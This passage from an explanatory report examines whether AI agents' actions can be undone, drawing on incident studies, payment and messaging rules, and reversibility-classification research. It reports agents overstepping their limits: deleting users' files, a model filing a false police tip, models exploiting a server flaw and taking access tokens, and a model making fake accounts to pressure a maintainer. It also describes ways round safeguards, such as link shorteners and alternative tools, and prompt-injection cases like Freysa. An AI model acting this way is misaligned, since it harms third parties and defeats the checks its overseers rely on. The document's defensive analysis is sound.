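A much shorter command can do similar damage. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, includes a case in its series *coding agent horror stories* in which an agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder, including documents and family photos. The command doesn't move files to the trash. Recovery software can sometimes find deleted files, but many modern drives clear the space soon after a deletion, leaving nothing to recover.

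### A television series that no agent deleted

In October 2026, several reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, blamed an AI agent for the loss of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The claim came from the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. According to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), the newspaper wrote that the production company had given an agent access to its servers and that the agent deleted the edited episodes five weeks before the premiere.

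*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the episodes by mistake and that AI had played no part. A backup had also failed. TV4's investigation wasn't independent, since the show was its own, but unless better evidence emerges, the case doesn't belong in a list of agent incidents.

It does show how limited a recovery can be. The raw footage survived, so editors can make the episodes again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work. An inventory should therefore record whether a backup contains the finished work or only the material needed to redo it, and when someone last restored anything from the backup.

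### What 290 reports show

To look for patterns across many more cases, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws (11). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

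The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. Among the incidents and attacks whose outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss (total loss in 23%, partial in 17%), 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse, for instance with Git. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project's folder, where Git can't undo it.

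The researchers sorted the causes by whether the model, the harness or the user's review contributed. One report can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

| Contributor | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | It took an action the user didn't intend (130), failed to follow instructions (56) or followed an attacker's instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Its safeguards failed (147), or its fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
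| User review | 105 | The user had approved actions automatically (80), or the request for approval was uninformative (31) |

Attackers' instructions contributed to only 21 reports in this collection, so most of the damage required no attacker. The most common harness failure was a restriction that covered one tool but not another. For example, when the harness blocked its file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent could often read the same file with a shell command. Rules that were too strict also caused harm indirectly. One Cursor user turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

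In most of the 105 reports that involved user review, people had turned approval requests off rather than misjudged one, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Zhong and colleagues connect this with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many requests. In the 31 reports with uninformative requests, the harness showed the user a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains. The researchers therefore propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed their effects.

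The collection can't show how often agents damage files, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also can't show which product is safest. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex in 61, but the difference could reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. The 40% figure for permanent loss is probably too high for mistakes in general, since people who quickly restore a file have little reason to report it.

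The figures on user review have a similar gap. A person who notices the mistake in a request and refuses it has no damage to report, so the collection includes cases where confirmation failed but almost none where it worked.

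## When do messages, payments and physical actions become permanent?

A backup can restore a deleted file because a copy is as good as the original. But it can't undo an email that a supplier has read, a payment to a stranger's account or a robot's mixing of two chemicals. Whether anyone can reverse such actions depends on the people who receive the messages, the rules of the banks involved, or the physics of the change.

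### Sending, recalling and deleting messages

An email passes its commit point no later than when the recipient's mail server accepts it. Gmail's Undo Send button works only because Gmail waits 5 to 30 seconds before sending the message. Undo Send is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so a team shouldn't assume that Gmail will also delay emails its agent sends through Google's API.

Outlook, Microsoft's email program, can recall some messages that have already arrived. If the sender and the recipient have mailboxes in the same organization on Microsoft's cloud service, the service can delete the message from the recipient's mailbox. In some configurations, it can do this even after the recipient has opened the message. The project manager could recall an email with the wrong delivery date from a colleague's mailbox, but not from the supplier's, because the service can't delete anything from another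 company's server.

Chat apps often allow more time because one company runs the whole service. A WhatsApp user has a little over two days to delete a message for everyone in a conversation. By then most recipients will have read it, and some may have copied it.

A public post has even less predictable effects because the author doesn't know who will read it. On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points within minutes, then recovered once the news agency denied the report. Removing the post didn't reverse the trades of investors who had sold at the low. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with access to a company's account could cause a similar reaction.

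Other software may also forward a post before anyone can delete it. On GitHub, the code-sharing service, people who follow a discussion can receive each new comment by email. Deleting the comment does not delete those emails.

How long a message can be undone therefore depends on its audience as well as on the service. There may be time to delete a mistaken 3 a.m. post to 40 followers before anyone sees it, but some of the shop's 50,000 newsletter subscribers will open an email within a minute.

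After that, the sender can only issue a correction. This is a form of compensation, a second action that offsets the first without restoring the earlier state. The shop can email the same 50,000 people again, though some will read only the first email. The author of a public post can't be sure of reaching the same readers.

### A false tip to the police

Submitting a web form also sends a message, although a team may not think to list it. An agent with a browser can submit anything from a newsletter signup to a statement to the police.

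On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of the pages had a police tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. But the page gave no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

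Anthropic had told the model not to log in or open accounts, buy anything, type in personal data or make any destructive submission. The company acknowledges that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". They covered several actions that are hard to reverse, but "destructive" is a poor test for a message, because a message can be irreversible without deleting anything. For example, the sender of a tip can't take it back once the police have read it.

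A ban on submitting any form on a live website would have covered this case, but the harness would also have had to enforce it, which is difficult if the harness receives only mouse clicks. Blocking the browser's outgoing requests would be more reliable, though it would also stop harmless forms such as search boxes.

The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. ABC News reports that police did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether the next false tip would be too. If this one had reached detectives, they might have looked for a witness who didn't exist, and the tip gave no contact details for them to check.

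The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them in October. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and demanded that technology companies prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic believes the model was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The model's intent helps explain its behavior, but it would not have changed what a detective read.

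### Other actions on real websites

Anthropic's report also covers a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. The company did not name the agency. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) probably describes the same case. It reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice environments failed to load.

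Stopping before submission is the right boundary because the agency receives nothing until the forms are submitted. But if the model can still access the live site, only its compliance prevents it from submitting them. Once the forms are submitted, only the agency can remove them from its records.

The other cases involved requests to servers instead of messages to people. Bot Mutiny describes three of them:

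- Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's server. One of the server's scripts would send back whatever file a visitor requested. The model requested the code of the script itself, discovered a flaw in it and ran commands on the server.
- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
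- During a statistics project, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required fee.

An owner who learns of such an intrusion can cancel the token or fix the flaw, but can't undo the copying of data. The state agency could in principle bill Anthropic for compensation.

Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A short link hides the final address, so a rule that checks only the address in the agent's request can miss where the request ends up. Creating the link sends the full address, including any private data in it, to the company that runs the service.

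Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also built software that blocked all the described cases in tests, though this is weak evidence that it would block cases nobody has found yet. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

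In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents also took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI (2026) writes that in the most severe case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. The project's code was protected because changes needed the maintainer's approval, which the agent didn't control, but the fake accounts could contact the maintainer without any such approval.

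### How long a payment can be reversed

Suppose a customer's shopping agent buys a 90-euro coat from an online shop with a credit card. The shop asks the customer's bank to approve the payment, and the bank sets 90 euros aside. This is called authorization, and no money has moved yet. The shop then claims the money, which is called capture. The money passes between the banks at settlement, usually within a few business days.

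Before capture, the shop can cancel the authorization, and the bank then releases the 90 euros. This is close to a true reversal, but the customer's agent needs the shop to send the cancellation. Many shops authorize and capture in a single request, which leaves almost no time to cancel.

After capture, the shop can issue a refund, which is a new payment to the customer. It may take several days to arrive, and the shop may subtract a return fee. If the purchase was in a foreign currency, a change in the exchange rate can leave the customer with slightly more or less than they paid.

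If the shop refuses, the customer can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the card network. The customer needs a reason the network accepts, such as fraud or a coat that never arrived, and the shop can contest the claim.

An agent's mistake doesn't fit these grounds well. If the agent ordered the wrong size, the shop still delivered what it ordered. It is also hard to argue that the purchase was unauthorized, because the customer gave the agent the card. Under US rules for debit cards and electronic transfers, a payment generally counts as authorized if the account holder gave the means of access to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank that this person's payments were no longer authorized. Regulators wrote this rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software.

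Bank transfers usually leave the payer with fewer rights. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient's account within ten seconds, and the payer can't cancel it afterwards. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer goes out. This automated check can catch a wrong digit, but it won't stop an agent from paying a fraudulent invoice, because the fraudster can supply a name and account number that match.

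With a direct debit, the shop collects the money from the customer's account instead of the customer sending it. Under the European rules, a consumer can get an authorized direct debit back within eight weeks without giving a reason. Depending on how the agent pays, the customer could have eight weeks to undo the same 90-euro payment or no time at all.

Cryptocurrency payments have no bank that can reverse them. A blockchain is a shared record of payments that many computers extend one block at a time, and a payment becomes harder to remove as more blocks follow it. According to the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, if an attacker with 10% of the network's computing power tries to replace the record with a version that leaves out a payment, the chance of success is about 20% after one block and 0.02% after six. New blocks arrive about every ten minutes, so cautious recipients wait about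 an hour before treating a payment as final.

Other blockchains have firmer rules for when a payment becomes final. On Ethereum, this normally takes about 13 minutes. To reverse a payment after that, attackers would have to forfeit at least a third of the currency that the network's operators have deposited as security.

These waiting times protect the recipient but don't give the payer an hour to cancel. A Bitcoin payer can sometimes replace a payment with one that offers a higher fee, but only until the first payment enters a block. After that, the payer needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. Some companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them at a particular address, which stops a thief from spending them but doesn't by itself return them to the owner.

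| Payment | Who can reverse or offset it | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment before capture | The merchant, by canceling the authorization | About a week for most online purchases, and up to about 30 days for some hotels and car rentals |
| Card payment after capture | The merchant, with a refund | The merchant's return policy, or the law where it gives a right to return goods |
| Disputed card payment | The buyer's bank, with a chargeback | Often 120 days from the purchase or the expected delivery |
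| European direct debit | The payer's bank | 8 weeks, or 13 months if the payer never authorized it |
| US bank payment through the ACH network | The sender's bank, for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | 5 banking days |
| Instant euro transfer | The recipient, by agreeing to return it | No right to cancel once sent |
| Bitcoin payment | The recipient, by sending it back | The sender can sometimes replace it before it enters a block, often within about 10 minutes |

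If an agent pays a fraudster who empties the account the same day, the sender's bank may recover nothing, even if the time limit is generous and its request is valid.

### What a signed mandate records

A card number doesn't show whether the cardholder wanted a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, tries to provide that evidence through mandates. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the buyer approved, and the signature makes later changes detectable.

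In the first version of the protocol, a buyer who is present approves a cart mandate, which is a list of the items and the total price signed by the shop. The buyer reviews the list on a trusted device and signs it too. If the agent then adds a second coat, the signatures no longer match the order. The approval therefore applies only to that exact purchase, whereas a program can still replace a Gmail draft that a manager has approved when it sends the email.

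A buyer who will be absent can sign an intent mandate in advance. The mandate describes the purchase in ordinary language, sets an expiry time, and specifies whether the buyer must still confirm the final cart. It can also limit the agent to certain merchants or products. An optional field lets the buyer require, before paying, that the purchase be refundable. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

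The signatures can't prove what the customer meant. Suppose a customer signs a request for "a white coat under 100 euros" and the agent buys a laboratory coat. The record proves that the customer wrote those words, and the purchase satisfies them. An instruction planted in a product review could also steer the agent toward an overpriced coat from a real shop. The shop's signature would be valid, and the customer might sign the cart without knowing about a better offer.

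AP2 doesn't create a new way to get money back, so once a payment has gone through, the customer depends on the same refunds and chargebacks as any other buyer. A signed mandate could help a customer whose agent exceeded its limits, because it shows what those limits were. It could also help a shop defeat a chargeback by proving that the customer approved the purchase. Banks, card networks and courts still have to decide who pays when an agent follows the wording of a mandate but not what the customer meant.

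### Two agents that lost money

In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a cryptocurrency wallet and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money, and most of each fee went into the wallet. In the 482nd message, a player told the agent that its tool for approving transfers was for receiving money, then offered to contribute 100 dollars. The agent called the tool and sent the player its whole balance, about 47,000 dollars.

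Freysa was a contest, so the organizers expected to lose the money eventually. But a business could make the same mistake of protecting a wallet with only an instruction. A limit in the wallet's software would have stopped the transfer however the model interpreted its tools.

An agent can also lose money through payments that nobody would dispute. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model gave discounts to customers who asked for them and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The business's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. For a while the model also told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented.

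Each discounted sale was a valid purchase by a satisfied customer, so chargebacks could not recover the money. Requiring confirmation for large payments would not have caught most of the loss either. A limit on total weekly losses would have worked better.

Both cases were experiments. Public evidence of agents losing money in ordinary businesses is harder to find, perhaps partly because a company that refunds a few customers has no reason to announce it.

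### Physical actions without an inverse

Many physical actions cannot be undone, even if the machine can be returned to its earlier position. If an agent opens a valve by mistake, a second command can close it, but the liquid that escaped stays on the floor. Resetting the machine is enough for some harmless actions, such as turning on a light or moving an empty robot arm.

Physical processes can also continue after the last command. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 50 kilometers an hour (13.9 meters a second), with a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, that comes to about 14 meters. If a pedestrian is standing 10 meters ahead, braking can no longer prevent the collision. At 100 kilometers an hour, the distance is about 55 meters. The commit point therefore comes earlier as the car goes faster, and a person asked for confirmation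 after that point can't prevent the harm.

Engineers often rely on interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from entering a dangerous condition. In many factories, opening the door of a robot's enclosure cuts power to the motors through a separate safety circuit. An agent's tool calls can't override this circuit if the agent has no access to the circuit's settings.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows why this independence matters. It gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, in six accidents between 1985 and 1987 that Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated. The older Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, but the manufacturer left many of these protections to software in the newer model. One of the software faults was also in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but harmed nobody because the hardware prevented the overdose.

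An interlock usually puts the machine into a safe state, a condition in which it can't do further harm. For a power saw, that means stopping, but cutting the power to some other machines can be dangerous. A robot arm without power may drop its load unless a brake holds it, and a chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines therefore distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

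The right safe state can change from one moment to the next. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was, although leaving the traffic lane is sensible after many collisions. An agent controlling a vehicle would face the same problem, though the taxi's driving software wasn't an agent making tool calls.

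### Laboratories, vehicles and industry

Agents built on language models already direct some physical work. In 2023 Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described Coscientist, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and wrote code for laboratory equipment to run them. People still moved the sample plates between instruments by hand, which gave them a chance to notice mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory. Software checked that each design was workable before the equipment ran it.

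In a laboratory, a check can reject an impossible volume, and an interlock can keep a person's hand away from a moving robotic arm. Neither necessarily prevents a safe experiment from using up the only sample of a rare material. The inventory for a laboratory therefore needs to record which materials are replaceable.

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars, about 450 meters in total, along routes planned with Claude models. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They had to check beforehand because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have stopped the rover in time if it had headed for a hazard. The rover's own hazard detection provided further protection.

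In 2018, Google gave an earlier kind of AI, from its DeepMind laboratory, direct control over the cooling of several data centers. Every five minutes the system chose new settings and checked them against safety limits the operators had set. The data center's local control system then checked them again. Operators could take back control at any time. Bad cooling settings are relatively easy to correct in time because temperatures change slowly.

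There is little evidence of physical accidents caused by language-model agents. The projects above reported no injuries, but they were closely supervised, and the organizations that ran them wrote the reports. However, in 2024 Robey and colleagues used specially written prompts to make robots controlled by language models accept harmful tasks, including a commercially available robot dog. Their experiments show the risk from attackers, but not how often accidents happen in ordinary use. For now, the case for interlocks rests mainly on accidents with older machines such as the Therac-25.

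For an inventory, the three channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Commit point | Undo window | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The harness releases the message, post or form | Until someone reads it or other software acts on it, and only if the service allows recall or deletion | The sender or the service can remove some copies, but nobody can undo the reading |
| Payments | The harness submits the order or transfer | From none for an instant transfer to several months for some card disputes | The merchant, a bank or the recipient, depending on the method |
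| Physical actions | The last moment at which the machine can still stop in time | Often none once the material has changed or the collision has happened | Often nobody, though people may be able to repair or replace what was damaged |

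## How can one tell in advance whether an action can be undone?

Anyone filling in an inventory has to judge, before the agent acts, whether an action can be undone. A person can do this by hand for the shop's six tools. An agent with hundreds of tools from outside developers needs a more systematic method, such as a label on each tool or a program that searches for a way to reverse the action. Both methods depend on an idea from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

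### Reverse plans

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat the state of the world as the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it. It then deletes some facts and adds others, so taking action *a* in state *s* gives a new state:

*a*[*s*] = (*s* without the facts that *a* deletes) plus the facts that *a* adds

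The action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads from *a*[*s*] back to exactly *s*. This sequence is the reverse plan.

Whether a reverse plan exists depends on which states one considers. Address edits, for instance, are reversible for orders still in the shop's warehouse, but not for all orders.

A stricter version of the definition requires a single reverse plan that works in every state, and an ordinary overwrite fails it. Suppose an order's address is either "4 Hill Road" or "9 Lake Street", and the agent replaces it with "12 Mill Lane". The database then looks the same in both cases, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the right address. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the general rule that if an action changes something its preconditions don't specify, different starting states can become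 identical, and no single plan is then guaranteed to restore each of them. The agent can avoid this by saving the old address somewhere else before the edit.

Even in a small, fully described world, searching for a reverse plan, one that undoes an action, can take a very long time. Deciding whether an action has a reasonably short reverse plan that works in every state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

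Nobody can write down every relevant fact about a live deployment. If a model of a shop leaves out whether a customer has read an email, a planning program could return deleting the copy in the sent folder as a "reverse plan" for sending it.

### The cost of getting back

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a one-click undo from a month of legal letters. Canonaco and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase ask how hard an action is to undo and whether undoing it is certain to work. In planning theory, an action is weakly reversible if every possible outcome has a way back that might fail, and strongly reversible if some plan is sure to get back eventually. PocketOS's database was at best weakly reversible, because for a time Railway couldn't say whether the recovery would succeed.

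In the paper's main example, a shopping agent searches for a product, puts it in a cart and places an order. Every action costs 1 unit, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. To undo an order that hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches again and refills the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, so the total is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

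But the product may sell out just as the agent puts it back in the cart, which sends the agent back to the search, and this could happen any number of times. The agent will eventually get its full cart back as long as it doesn't fail forever, but the cost of doing so has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the worst-case cost has a small, known limit, and ask a person when it has no acceptable limit.

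They tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. It found a way to undo 900 of them, of which 383 had a fixed worst-case cost and 506 were guaranteed to be reversible but with no limit on the cost. It proved 158 irreversible and could not classify the other 813. The proportions mean little for real tools, since 504 of the 506 unlimited cases came from a single problem domain. The 813 unclassified actions are more informative, because the method failed on them even though the test problems were artificial and completely described. An agent's tools rarely have such complete descriptions.

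A simple scale leaves out more than cost. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists other properties that matter when something goes wrong halfway, such as idempotence, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. Suppose the shop's agent requests a refund and the connection drops before the payment provider answers. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the refund went through, the customer may get nothing. If it tries to reverse a refund that never happened, it may charge the customer for no reason. Knowing that refunds are reversible doesn't help here. The agent needs a way to ask the provider what happened, or a request number that stops the provider from paying the same refund twice.

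Reversing one action may also not be enough to reverse a whole plan. In another of their examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed and the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has still spent 900 euros on a trip that won't happen.

### The labels that MCP provides

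The labels that MCP servers can attach to their tools are the only widespread attempt to supply this kind of information. Four true-or-false labels indicate whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Any label the developer leaves out defaults to the riskier value.

None of the four labels shows whether an action can be undone. In the Model Context Protocol, "destructive" means the opposite of "additive", so a developer could reasonably label an email tool non-destructive. Anthropic's ban on "destructive" submissions had the same gap. The labels also can't specify an undo window, a compensating action or who can restore the earlier state.

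Many developers don't label their tools at all. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) covers 2,766 tools on 195 randomly chosen servers, and 58.8% of the tools had no labels. Developers tended to label either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found at least one on 74% of them, but one publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and gave each of them all four labels. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful value for "destructive", since that label doesn't apply to read-only tools.

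Even an accurate label matters only if the harness uses it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, labeling an ordinary tool "destructive" changed nothing, because the harness either asked for approval regardless of the label or ran the call without asking.

Stricter use of the labels would let fewer destructive tools run without approval, but applications would also ask far more often about harmless ones. The researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in their study. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run by default without anyone approving it. If every application asked before using any tool without a reassuring label, this would fall to 5.4%. For tools that had looked suspicious but turned out not to be destructive, the share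 of pairs in which the user has to answer would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Deciding which tools are destructive required judgment. Yao and colleagues had AI models classify the tools, then had two people check a sample of 60. The people were sure about 56 of these and disagreed with the models on five. All five were actions, such as renaming a project, that the models called destructive but the people considered reversible or harmless.

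### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more detailed label. Their Reversibility Classes, published in November, run from R0 to R4. The examples in this table apply them to the shop:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Looking up an order | Act |
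| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing an address after saving the old one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Canceling an order that the shop can place again without its discount | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a record that only a database administrator can restore | Ask every time |
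| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Emailing 50,000 customers | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have permission to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes can meet the first requirement but fail the other two. The deletion of PocketOS's volume failed the second because only Railway's staff could restore it.

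A tool's class can depend on its arguments, so each tool starts in the class for the broadest thing it can do, and rules can lower the class for particular calls. A tool that edits files might start at R3, for example, and drop to R0 when the agent requests only a preview. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that such a rule specify the safe form exactly instead of checking that dangerous words are absent. A database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. If an argument is missing or no rule fits, the call keeps the tool's starting class.

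A tool that nobody has classified gets R4, unless a trusted server's MCP labels support a lower class. With this default, failing to classify a tool leads to an unnecessary request for approval instead of an unnoticed deletion. A team can lower an action's class for its own deployment if it records the reason, unless the action discloses information. The team can also move an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The software then requires confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs, and otherwise applies the original class. It doesn't make the copy itself and can't check whether the copy is complete.

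### A registry of draft judgments

Waghmare and Sufi used the classes to rate 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. People may rarely use those tools, though, so the counts don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions. In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of tool calls irreversible.

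The researchers could compare 481 of the tools with their MCP labels, which they translated into classes. For example, a read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside parties became R4. The translated classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. No combination of MCP labels translates into R2, because the labels can't express compensation. If a harness required approval for tools in R2 and above, using the MCP labels instead of the registry would make it skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the registry, and require approval for 41 that don't.

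Neither side of this comparison is known to be right. The researchers drafted the registry with AI assistance, and its entries are still marked as drafts. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them.

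The disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Class in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review included every R1 and R2 tool, and these are rare, so the overall match of 51% is lower than a random sample would give. Weighting each class by its size gives about 74%. But the R1 result is the most worrying, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a class that requires approval.

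Some of the differences came from assumptions that the definitions leave open. The registry doesn't count incidental notifications, so if changing a shared document also emails its followers, only the change to the document is rated. A reviewer who counts the email will choose a higher class. Reviewers can also differ on who is available to carry out a recovery. Other differences were mistakes. For example, the AI system proposed R0 for a tool that searches web pages because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

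The software gave the expected class in all 738 checks, so it follows its rules reliably. The checks can't show whether the rules are right, because the researchers derived the expected classes from those same rules. In their recovery experiments, the documented way to undo one R1 action didn't always restore everything.

### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to work out for each call whether a gate built on the classes would have asked for approval. The runs came from two public benchmarks, one that tests agents against prompt injection and one in which agents handle customer service.

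Once an agent has read any data, the gate also classifies every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This gate was compared with a simpler one that requires confirmation before every write action.

In 47 runs, attackers achieved their goal through planted instructions, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these. The gate with the classes would have required confirmation for all 29 actions, and the simpler gate for 18 of them. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gates would have required confirmation 1,904 and 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each.

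All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the count fell back to 18. The replay is therefore good evidence for watching web requests after an agent has read private data, but weak evidence for the five classes, since they didn't reduce the number of approval requests. It also can't show how many attacks people would have stopped, because nobody was there to answer those requests.

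### Searching for a way back

In October 2026, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, took a different approach. Instead of giving each tool a class, their program looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call and scores it from 0 to 1. It searches a handwritten list of relations between tools, in which each entry that offers a way back has a weight *w*, the author's confidence in it. There are five types of relation:

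| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool undoes the change exactly | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own change while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the change at a known loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | The action uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The action sends something to an outside party | 0 |

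The score of a sequence is the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks anything below 0.80.

Suppose the shop writes such a list. An address edit has bounded reversibility with a weight of 0.95, so it scores 0.95 until the parcel ships. The shop also adds a tool for canceling orders. Staff can place a canceled order again, but the customer loses a discount, so the list records a compensation with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.10. The cancellation scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. An agent that edits the address and then cancels the order gets the lower score, 0.81, and may go ahead.

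If the person who wrote the list had put the loss at 0.12, the cancellation would score 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792, and the program would block it. If the agent also emails the customer, the email scores 0, and so does the whole sequence.

So a difference of two percentage points in someone's estimate can decide whether an action runs. This problem arose in the researchers' tests, where 105 of the 979 sequences that the program approved scored exactly 0.81.

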